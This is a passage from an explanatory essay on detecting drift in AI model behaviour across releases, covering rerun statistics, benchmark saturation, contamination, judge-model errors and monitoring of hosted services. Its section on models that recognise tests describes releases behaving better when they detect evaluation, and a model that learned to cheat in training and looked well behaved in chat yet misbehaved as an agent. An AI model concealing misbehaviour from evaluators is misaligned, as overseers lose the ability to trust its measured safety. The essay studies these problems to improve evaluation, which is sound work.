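Cacioli's check against chance tests only the direction of the changes. The software shuffled the labels "old" and "new" 1,000 times and recounted. Swapping the labels on a question turns an improvement into a deterioration, but the question still counts as changed. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of the 560 Qwen changes, improvements would exceed 299, the threshold Cacioli reports, about 5% of the time. The 306 actual improvements exceeded that threshold and the 254 deteriorations did not. This is weak evidence that improvements outnumbered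 deteriorations, and it does not show that the 254 deteriorations were noise.

### Luck at the extremes, and losses in single subjects

The changes were mostly improvements on difficult questions and declines on easy ones. Of the 454 analysed questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most twice in ten tries, Llama 3.1 reliably improved on 163 and got worse on none. Of the 187 that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least eight times, Llama 3.1 got worse on 105 and improved on none.

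Much of this pattern is regression toward the mean, so it doesn't show that the new release learned the hard material and forgot the easy material. A score near zero has little room to fall, and some questions scored near zero only because the old release was unlucky, so they would tend to score higher in any rerun. Cacioli strengthened the effect by leaving out of this part of the analysis the questions that both releases always got wrong or both always got right. A question that Llama 3 never got right therefore stayed in only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once. Sorting the questions by the average of the two releases' scores, instead of by the old release's score alone, would remove most of the distortion.

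Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, with 0.66 improvements for every deterioration. Qwen 3 improved in physics but got worse in law, with 0.80 improvements for every deterioration. Cacioli argues that regression does not explain these differences between subjects. The argument is sound, because luck produces about as many gains as losses within each subject. Someone who upgraded to Llama 3.1 for physics problems because its total score had risen would have got a model that was worse at physics.

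The two pairs also changed on different questions. Among the 431 questions that Cacioli could analyse in both pairs, the correlation between the Llama and Qwen indices was only 0.11. A fault in the questions or the scoring would probably have affected both pairs alike, so each pair was a partial control for the other.

Most benchmarks take a single answer to each question, usually at temperature 0. For the Llama pair, that method missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes it could have found, or 42%. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, the correct answer is still the most probable, so the single answer does not change. The method also flagged 329 questions as changed, but according to the index, a quarter of those had not reliably changed. Both figures assume the index is correct, so some of the "missed" changes may have been noise. By Cacioli's estimate, only three answers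 per question would be needed for a reliability of 0.90.

### Twelve releases in four lines

Two pairs of releases can show change, but showing a trend takes at least three releases in a row. In *The Moving Target*, Zhichao Fan and colleagues tested three releases from each of four open-weight lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. None had more than 12 billion parameters. The researchers drew 200 questions from each of five benchmarks that developers use to show that a model is trustworthy. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover social stereotypes, ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic text, and XSTest tests whether it can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that look dangerous. The researchers gave every model each question in three prompt templates, one plain, one with explicit instructions and one that asked for some reasoning first. That made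 180 test runs and about 36,000 answers.

With four model lines, three releases per line and five benchmarks, there were 40 changes in score between adjacent releases. The average change, ignoring direction, was 8.00 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers simulated models that never changed by pooling each line's results over its three releases and drawing random scores around the pooled rate. Sampling alone produced an average change of 2.22 points, so the observed average was 3.6 times as large.

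The simulation gives only a rough estimate of noise. It treats the three templates as independent evidence, although they repeat the same 200 questions. If the second and third templates added no information, the reference would rise to about 3.8 points, still less than half the observed change. The simulation also ignores that every model answered the same questions at temperature 0, where an unchanged model would repeat nearly all its answers. For a claim about these particular questions, 2.22 points therefore overstates the noise. The change in scores was real, and the average change stayed between 6.36 and 9.43 points when the researchers left out any one benchmark or line, or scored unreadable answers as wrong.

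The changes are harder to interpret because four of the five benchmarks are not in their standard form. The original CrowS-Pairs test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences, but Fan and colleagues asked the model to pick one. Two of the four are synthetic substitutes whose answer keys come from simple rules. In the XSTest version, the category of the request determines whether refusing is correct. The model answers a yes-or-no question about the request, and its answer may not match how it would respond to the request itself.

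Formatting may also have affected some scores. On TruthfulQA, successive Qwen releases scored 42.5%, 51.3% and 24.7%. The drop may be real, but the software limited replies to 64 tokens and, when the template asked for reasoning, took the last option letter in the reply as the answer. A model that wrote longer replies could have been cut off before reaching its conclusion. The researchers kept only the totals for each run, so nobody can check this from their records, but anyone can download the same releases and repeat the test.

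The published scores show little sign of a steady direction. Nineteen of the 40 changes were declines. Of the 20 series of three scores, 9 rise twice or fall twice. If each release's score were an independent draw, about 7 would do so, because two of the six possible orders of three numbers run in one direction. If each score instead moved at random from the previous one, the expected number would be 10. A steady drift that was large compared with the other changes would have made nearly all 20 rise twice or fall twice.

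Four of the nine come from the Yi line. Its last step, from the second model to the third, compares the 6-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Yi-1.5, which the developer published together, so it does not really measure change over time. At Rothamsted, this would be a comparison of two treatments in one season. Differences in size do not explain the overall result, though, since the average change was 7.68 points for the five steps at constant size and 8.54 for the other three.

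### Hostile inputs and moral dilemmas

Studies of other behaviour have also found reversals. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested whether successive releases of closed GPT models and open-weight Llama and Qwen models had become harder to mislead. They gave the models classification tasks in which some of the instructions or questions were deliberately distorted, and found no consistent improvement in any of the three families.

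Liu and colleagues' most dramatic result came from ordinary inputs. When asked whether sentences expressed a positive or a negative opinion, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 classified 18.9% correctly, while the versions before and after it scored 87.4% and 74.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the November version had probably not lost the ability to tell the two apart. The researchers examined its replies and found that it often ignored the required answer format. The drop was a real change in behaviour, but a tester who saw only the score could mistake it for a loss of ability.

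In another test, the models chose between a correct answer and a plausible false one. Among the GPT-3.5 versions, the June 2023 one did best on dialogue and question answering but worst on summaries. A further experiment may help to explain such trade-offs. When the researchers fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen2 model for safety on about 20,000 examples, it became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards but worse at three of the classification tasks. A developer who improves one behaviour in each release can therefore unintentionally improve or worsen others.

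Moral choices can change just as abruptly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) presented 52 closed and open-weight models with accidents in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Most models judged 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios, so sampling noise was small. For each of nine characteristics, the researchers calculated how much it changed the probability that the model would spare a group. Obeying the law raised that probability by 0.7 in the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but made almost no difference in the later versions. The first two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians by 0.7, and the next favoured pedestrians by the same amount. The GPT-4 versions from March 2023 to January 2024 hardly changed.

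Ahmad and Takemoto also combined the nine preferences into one distance from the average human judgment. It fell from 1.1 to 0.8 between the small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. For the 70-billion-parameter models, it was 0.7 in both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and 0.8 in Llama 3.3. It rose from 0.9 to 1.1 in later Gemini versions. Two releases can be equally far from the human average and still disagree with each other, so a flat series of distances is poor evidence that the model's preferences stayed the same.

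Kaplan also cites a study by Naser (2026), who traced moral values across releases of 14 models, but gives no figures from it. He adds that none of the studies of released models he reviewed, including Naser's, states how small a change it could have detected.

### How many releases a trend needs

A tester with a longer series could fit a straight line to the scores and ask whether its slope differs from zero. With equally spaced releases, the smallest slope that the test would detect 80% of the time is

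2.8 × σ / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores around the line, *t* is the release's number in the series and *t̄* is the average of those numbers. The 2.8 is the multiplier from the calculation of minimum detectable drift. For five releases the sum is 10, and for ten it is 82.5. Doubling the length of the series therefore makes the slope nearly three times as precise, mainly because the later releases lie further from the middle.

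Suppose each score has a sampling error of 0.8 points, about the precision of Kaplan's best measurements. With no other noise, the smallest slope detectable with ten releases is about 0.25 points per release, as calculated earlier. But releases also differ for reasons unrelated to the trend, such as a new mixture of training data. If they scatter around the trend line by 3 points, σ becomes √(0.8² + 3²), or 3.1, and the smallest detectable slope rises to about 1 point per release.

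| Number of releases | Sampling error only | Releases also scatter by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The figures are illustrative slopes in points per release, not estimates for any real model. They are too optimistic for short series because they are calculated as if the tester already knew how much releases scatter. A null test can measure sampling error, but the tester has to estimate the scatter between releases from the same few scores as the slope. Allowing for that raises the ten-release figure in the last column only slightly, to about 1.1 points. The five-release figure rises to about 4 and the three-release figure to more than 30, which makes three releases practically useless for this purpose.

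Asking more questions barely helps when the releases' scores scatter around the trend. Even with no sampling error, detecting a trend across ten releases would take a slope of 0.92 points instead of 0.96. An AI tester needs more releases, just as Fisher needed more harvests. Weighing the grain more accurately would not have made the seasons more alike.

The assumed scatter of 3 points is plausible but uncertain. Cacioli's totals rose by 1.6 and 2.8 points, which suggests less scatter. Fan and colleagues found an average change of 8 points, which is what independent scores with a standard deviation of about 7 points would produce. With that much scatter, ten releases would reveal a trend only if its slope were at least about 2.2 points per release, or nearly 20 points over the series.

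The formula also assumes that each release's score scatters independently around the line, which may be wrong if developers build each model on the one before. If every release differs from its predecessor by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, then after nine such steps the last score will typically be 9 points away from the first, an average of 1 point per release, even with no real drift. A straight line fitted to such a series can look convincing. With ten releases, a tester could reliably detect a real drift on top of these random steps only if it were at least about 2.8 points per release.

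Fitting a line can also make a single jump look like a trend. Liu and colleagues tested four successive GPT-4 versions on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the versions scored 87.1%, 83.7%, 85.9% and 68.5%. The best-fitting line falls by about 5 points per release, but nearly the whole decline came with the last version, at the end of the series, where Fisher trusted his curves least.

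### Political answers and the case for slow drift

The most consistent reports of movement in one direction concern the politics of closed models. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, gave political questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated identifiers. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning. *“Turning right”?* (2025) reports more than 3,000 runs of an adapted Political Compass Test on several versions of ChatGPT. The newer versions had moved significantly to the right but stayed in the test's libertarian-left quadrant.

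Two teams with different questionnaires reached the same conclusion, so a quirk of one questionnaire probably doesn't explain it. But both teams studied OpenAI's models, so their findings are not independent evidence of how releases change, just as Fisher's rainfall results from Broadbalk's thirteen plots were not independent of each other. The thousands of answers make each model's position precise, but they don't increase the number of releases. Four scores in random order will rise steadily or fall steadily one time in twelve. A difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 could also have arisen between two consecutive releases.

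*Changing Tunes* (2026) offers some evidence on when models change. The researchers questioned closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week and found a small rightward shift over 36 weeks, which often coincided with the arrival of new versions. That fits a series of steps better than a continuous slide, although small steps in one direction would still amount to slow drift for a tester's purposes.

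*Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) reports that as ChatGPT models became more capable, they gave decidedly more utilitarian answers, meaning that they favoured the best overall outcome. The evidence is narrow because the study used only the two most famous dilemmas in ethics. A model has probably met these many times in training, so its answers may not represent its moral reasoning in general.

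Closed models also limit how far such findings can be checked. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) collected political conversations with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July. The two models differed in which users they would give an opinion to. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question and to the first follow-up that pressed for one. Grok 3 is no longer available, so researchers can rescore the stored conversations but can't ask it new questions or run it beside Grok 4.3 to rule out a change in the served system.

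The reruns support the claim that adjacent releases often differ by large amounts, in both directions. Slow drift remains unproven. The political results are the most likely example of it, but they cover too few releases to distinguish a trend from a few steps that happened to go the same way. The studies by Cacioli and by Fan and colleagues preserved their models best, but they cover only two or three releases per line. Rerunning ten or more releases from one open-weight line together, with a null test for each, would test for drift much better.

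## How a frozen test set loses its ability to measure

A frozen test set can stop working over the years it can take to release ten versions of a model, even if nobody edits it. Similarly, a constant yearly dose of phosphorus eventually saturated the soil at Broadbalk. A test can stop working because models answer nearly every question correctly, because the questions were in their training data, or because the models detect that they are being tested. The scorer can also change while the questions stay the same.

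### Scores near 100%

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Some problems in its top level, Tier 4, could take a specialist days. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to a report in the Chinese technology press, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

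The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two of the remaining 43 are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 problems out of 41. If all 19 faulty problems had been unanswerable, a perfect model would have scored about 62% on the original 50. The revision therefore raised the highest achievable score, but it can't account for most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

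Epoch AI had earlier known of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be safe, but the 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42%. Other hard benchmarks also contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam found faulty reference answers in 16. A model that always gave the right answer would score about 84% on those questions, and one that scored much higher would probably have learned the faulty answers.

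Suppose that each new release doubles the odds of a correct answer, starting from even odds. The scores would be 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97% and 98.5%. The first doubling adds 17 points, but the last, near the ceiling, adds only 1.5. On a test of 41 problems, that last gain is about 0.6 of a problem, which is less than the chance variation in either score. A saturated test can also miss the start of a decline, because a drop from 98.5% to 97% would be just as hard to detect.

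A finer marking scale doesn't help if answers already get top marks. Kaplan had a second judge model grade replies from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, 97% of replies from the Qwen version trained only on correct advice got a 7, so the finer scale missed the drift at the 75% harmful share, just as the simpler labels had.

Repeated trials can recover some of the lost information. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

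Part of this spread is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time has an 88.5% chance of getting four independent answers right in a row, and one that is right 99% of the time has a 96% chance, so a gap of 2 points grows to 7.5. The noise also grows, so the gain in precision comes from collecting more answers, not from the stricter rule.

Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models available in mid-2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. Testers should be careful about copying this method. It left room for improvement, but some of those failures were bad luck, so the same five models would probably do better if they tried again. Fresh runs would remove that effect, but the questions would still be weighted toward those five models' weaknesses. A later release with different weaknesses could therefore look better without being better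 overall.

### Questions that enter the training data

A test set is contaminated when its questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. Suppose that 50 of 500 frozen questions leak before the next release. If that release would have got 60% of the 50 right without the leak and now gets them all right, its total score rises by 4 percentage points with no change in ability. If a few more questions leak before each release, the score climbs gradually, as it would with a real improvement. A control model's score does not reveal the leak, because its training ended beforehand.

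One defence is to draw a new sample of questions for each run instead of using a fixed list. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 60 models over 30 months, from June 2023 to December 2025. They built a private bank of over 220,000 questions from Chinese university examinations, using a language model to turn 78,009 originals into variants. For each run, their software drew 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten subjects, and GPT-4o marked the answers from 0 to 3. Each model had at least three runs, usually within a week of its release.

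Scores rose over the period and levelled off at around 90 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to limits in current models. Other benchmarks have had faulty answer keys, so errors in the questions or the marking could account for some of the missing points, although two annotators had reviewed each original question.

To look for leaks, researchers hid parts of 1,000 questions from each of several tests and counted how many each model could restore within three attempts.

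| Model | C-Eval (public, Chinese) | AGIEval (public, English part) | Private bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 136 | 97 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 224 | 179 | 179 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 117 | 66 | 76 |
| o3-mini | 45 | 58 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 54 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72 | 55 | 36 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks suffer from severe leakage. The comparison with C-Eval supports this conclusion for five of the six models, but only three models restored more questions from the English part of AGIEval than from the private bank. Claude Sonnet 4 also restored 179 private questions, perhaps because their wording was easy to guess or because the original examinations were already online.

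Drawing a fresh sample of questions for each test limits the damage from a leak, because any one question rarely comes up. But two models then answer different questions, so a tester can't measure churn or cancel out differences in question difficulty. If answers are marked right or wrong and both models score around 90%, the minimum detectable drift is about 3.8 points with two separate draws of 1,000 questions. It would be about 2.7 points if both models answered the same 1,000 questions and their results had a correlation of 0.5.

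Zhang and colleagues try to compensate by dividing each model's score by that of a reference model, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro. In principle, the reference model works like a control, because their formula compares the two models on the same questions. But in the published results they divided every model's score by the same number, 93.67, which cannot correct for one model having drawn harder questions than another. Still, the rankings did not change when they redrew the questions, so the method seems good enough for ranking models several points apart.

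It is less suited to tracking slow drift. The bank grew during the study, so later models were tested on items from a different pool. Zhang and colleagues have since published the whole bank, and developers can now train on it, deliberately or not.

A tester who prefers a fixed list can withhold part of it to check for leaks. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of those it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Tier 4 has so few problems that only a large leak would have produced a significant difference.

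Another check is to test a model on material too recent to be in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, built from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months because exposure to older ones might have affected the results. Such a test stops working as a check once developers train on later data. It can show whether one release's score is inflated, but a series of these tests would use different questions each time.

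### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Kaplan's questions were easy to recognise as test questions. Two judge models rated them 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. Across the 30 self-interest questions, Kaplan found essentially no correlation between how test-like a question seemed and how much drift it showed.

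Kaplan also counted how often the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested. For the unmodified Qwen and all the versions trained on medical advice, it did so on 11% to 15% of prompts. The figure rose to 75% when he put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, yet that condition produced no drift. These results are reassuring about accidental drift in these two small models, but they provide little evidence about a model that hides a change on purpose. Kaplan also had no sample of real users' questions to compare with his own.

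The evidence Kaplan cites on larger models is mixed. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size, and a 2026 benchmark called EvalDetectBench measures this ability in frontier models. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. More worryingly, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave further safety training on chat-style prompts to a model that had learned to cheat during training, and found that it looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

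Models could recognise a fixed test more often from release to release, which would distort a long series of results. Suppose that each release misbehaves 20% of the time with real users but 2% of the time when it recognises a test, and that five successive releases recognise the test 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The measured rate of misbehaviour would fall by 3.6 points per release, from 18.2% to 14.6%, 11.0%, 7.4% and 3.8%, although the rate with real users would stay at 20%.

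A null test on any one release would look normal, and an old control model would keep scoring 18.2%, so the measurement would seem sound. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and reading the model's internal activity, but he did not test either defence against deliberate concealment. Drawing new questions also conflicts with keeping the test set frozen. A compromise would be to also give each release a small fresh sample of questions from real use, and to distrust any improvement that appears only on the frozen ones.

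### When the scorer's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge model doesn't need to be more capable than the models it scores. If its mistakes are the same before and after a change, they cancel in the comparison. A little algebra shows how far this holds. Let *p* be the true share of bad answers, *c* the share of bad answers that the judge catches and *w* the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as bad. The measured share of bad answers is *cp* + *w*(1 − *p*), so the measured change between two releases is

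(*c* − *w*) × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

As in a null test, the measured change is zero if the model hasn't changed, but a real change comes out too small. In a check against known examples, Kaplan's judge caught only 77% of the harmful medical answers and passed all the correct ones. With those error rates, a 10-point rise in harmful advice would appear as 7.7 points. If a judge missed every instance of some behaviour, the measured change in that behaviour would be zero.

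The argument also requires *c* and *w* to be the same for both releases, and they may not be. Suppose the judge passes every good answer and 20% of answers are bad in both releases, but the new release writes more fluently, so the judge wrongly passes 30% of its bad answers instead of 10%. The share of answers the judge accepts rises from 82% to 86%, even though the share of good answers hasn't changed. In Kaplan's study, the risk of this kind of error came from replies that misunderstood the question, because the judge still had to label them. When he excluded those replies, the 6-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen was no longer distinguishable from zero. A tester can check for this problem by having people mark a sample of answers from each release.

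The argument fails if the tester replaces the judge between two tests, because there is then no reason to expect the two judges' errors to be equal. An open-weight judge, such as the Llama model Kaplan used, is safer than a hosted one because the tester can store it. If a replacement is necessary, the tester can have the new judge grade all the stored answers and replace the whole series of scores, as Rothamsted did when it reanalysed its archived soil. Kaplan could add the 7-point grades later because he had kept every reply.

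A benchmark's maintainers can rescore stored answers if the scoring was wrong, but if the question was wrong, they have to run the models again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the scoring software, so staff rescored the solutions that models had already given. The other was in the wording of the problem, so staff had to give the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10%, and only two solved it.

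### The American reading scores of 1986

School testing offers an older and better documented case of a changed measure. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Officials delayed its 1986 reading results by at least four months because they were so strange. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported inexplicably large falls since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported that scores for 13-year-olds had risen slightly.

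A panel of experts blamed the apparent drop in NAEP reading scores on changes in the test's design and administration, according to Education Week's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988). But one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, held that the declines were real. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) later partly supported both views. According to Education Week (1990), it concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and recovered by 1988, and that the odd results probably arose because pupils had met the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes the apparent drop partly to changes in the order and context of the questions.

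So keeping a question's wording fixed was not enough. The AI equivalent would be moving a frozen question from its own prompt into a batch of ten, or putting new instructions in front of it. The damage also went beyond one year's figures. People had looked for faults in the test because they did not trust it enough to accept a surprising result, and someone at an AI lab who saw an unwelcome drop in safety scores would have the same reason to doubt them.

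Zwick and colleagues concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They did not rule out new questions, but recommended using them to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### Linking an old test to a new one

The safest way to replace a test that no longer measures well is to run the old and new tests on the same releases and work out how the scores correspond. Rothamsted used this kind of overlap when it changed how it harvested hay. When scores are close to 100%, it is better to convert them using odds than percentages, because adding percentage points could produce a score above 100%.

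Suppose an old release gets 80% of the old questions right and 50% of the new ones. Its odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 1 on the new one, so its odds are four times lower on the new test. A later release takes only the new test and gets 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by four gives 16 to 1, so it would have scored about 94% on the old test.

The link has its own error. If each test had 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that factor of four would run from about 2 to 7.5. Even if the later release's score were exact, its converted score could be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. Every score converted with the same factor has the same error, so testing more releases afterwards won't average it out. Running several old releases on both tests reduces the error and shows whether one factor fits them all. One factor may not fit them all, as Rothamsted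 found with old and modern wheat.

Anchor questions are an alternative that requires fewer resources. The tester keeps some of the old questions in the new test, perhaps 40 out of 100, and uses the results on those 40 to estimate how much harder or easier the other 60 are. The anchors must not have leaked or become so easy that nearly every model answers them correctly, and the NAEP case suggests that their position and surroundings should stay the same too.

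The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a related method, item response theory, to many benchmarks at once. It gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, all fitted to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared on one scale, if other models' scores connect the tests they did take.

Putting benchmarks on a single scale means assuming that they measure roughly one thing. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The overall index is useful for tracking general progress, but a tester looking for drift in one behaviour would need to link tests of that behaviour separately.

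Linking also needs releases that score somewhere in the middle of both tests, and these can be hard to find. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a newer Epoch benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in the proof-checking language Lean, which is a different kind of answer from the one Tier 4 requires. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. A score of zero gives no usable odds, and Astra's 40 out of 41 on Tier 4 gives very uncertain ones. A replacement therefore has to start while the old test still has room above the best scores.

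### Whether to change the questions

There are strong reasons to leave a test unchanged when the goal is to detect slow drift. A constant set of questions keeps the comparison between releases exact, and even a wrong answer key does limited harm if its errors stay the same. Each time the questions change, the new scores have to be linked to the old ones, and the link adds its own error. Even small changes can do damage, and Zwick writes that NAEP became much more cautious about seemingly insubstantial ones after 1986.

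But if testers had followed a rule never to change anything, they would have kept a Tier 4 with faults in up to 19 problems, and they would now have a test that the best model has almost completely solved. The time limits and budgets around the questions can also become outdated. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out. It reran only a selection of recent, high-scoring models, which was sensible for a leaderboard but meant that the older scores still came from the smaller budget.

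NAEP eventually kept two series. One preserves comparisons back to the early 1970s. The other starts in the 1990s, uses its own scale, and follows newer ideas about what to test. According to NAGB, the board that oversees the assessment, the trends do not quite match where the two series overlap. That is a reason to decide in advance which series to use for measuring change, since otherwise people can choose whichever trend they prefer.

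The same arrangement would suit AI releases better than either extreme. A tester would keep a private core of questions unchanged for as long as scores on it stay away from both ends of the scale, and would run newer questions beside it, leaving their scores out of the trend at first. Running both sets costs more, but questions cost little compared with wheat fields, and the newer set would already have a record of scores when the core could no longer distinguish between models.

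## Repeated questioning of AI services in public use

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun last year's ChatGPT. To track a hosted service, a tester has to question each version while it is running and keep the answers. The service name corresponds to a plot in Rothamsted's trials, and a missed round of questions, like a missed harvest, can't be recovered later.

### The prime-number test of 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first version, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

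Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite" (not prime). When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's usual answer had changed but that it had lost no ability, because neither version could test whether a number was prime.

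Chen and colleagues then revised the test by adding 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. On the revised test, GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test, and the June GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. The two teams therefore agree about June but disagree about March, because GPT-4's 84.0% that month looks like real skill.

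The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. A random draw includes many of these easy numbers, and about two-thirds of the composites in this range are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that checked only the last digit and called everything else prime would get all the primes and about 67% of the composites right, for about 84% overall. The match with the March version's score doesn't prove that it worked this way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its replies and found the reasoning mostly sound, although Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the replies tended to list the divisors to try without doing the divisions.

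Much of the fall came about because the June version did not follow the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, GPT-4's score fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Reply length is easy to record, and here it was a better clue to what had happened than the score.

The programming test went wrong in a similar way. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 problems and submitted the replies to an automatic checker. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the checker could not run code with those marks. With the marks removed, the rate rose from 52% to 70%. Software that depended on unformatted code would have stopped working in June, even though the code itself had improved.

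On opinion questions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the two versions, far more than either version changed when the researchers asked it twice. But OpenAI had published the March and June models as separate versions, so the study compared two known releases and did not detect a change in a service whose name stayed the same. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT through much of that year. ChatGPT's scores moved in steps, between March and April and again between June and July, but were stable in April and May. On one test of recognising emotions, the score rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell back to 25.1% in September.

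### One alias in August and October

The clearest case of an AI service changing while its name stayed the same comes from Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They used 14 opening messages on topics such as conspiracies and signs of mania. An AI model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. A judge model identified harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help, in each reply and rated each instance from 1 to 3.

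In mid-August 2025, an earlier project, SpiralBench, ran the same 14 openings through the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest`, and harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues used the alias in early October, helpful behaviour clearly outweighed harmful behaviour. ChatGPT-4o, reached through its own alias, behaved about the same on both dates. A change in the judge or the simulated user would probably have affected both models, so the cause was most likely in the GPT-5 service. OpenAI's documentation says the alias points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, which allows OpenAI to change the model behind it.

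Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants hold the October conversations in the ChatGPT app. The table gives the average intensity of each kind of behaviour per turn, as scored by two human graders.

| Model | Harmful, developer interface | Harmful, app | Helpful, developer interface | Helpful, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.7 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

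Software can send questions automatically through the developer interface, or API, so nearly all monitoring uses it. ChatGPT-4o's results were much worse through the API than in the app. The app may add its own system prompt, filters and tools, and these can change without affecting the API. Repeated API tests therefore track only the API, and a tester who wants to make claims about the app has to test it too.

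### Refusals on 421 social issues

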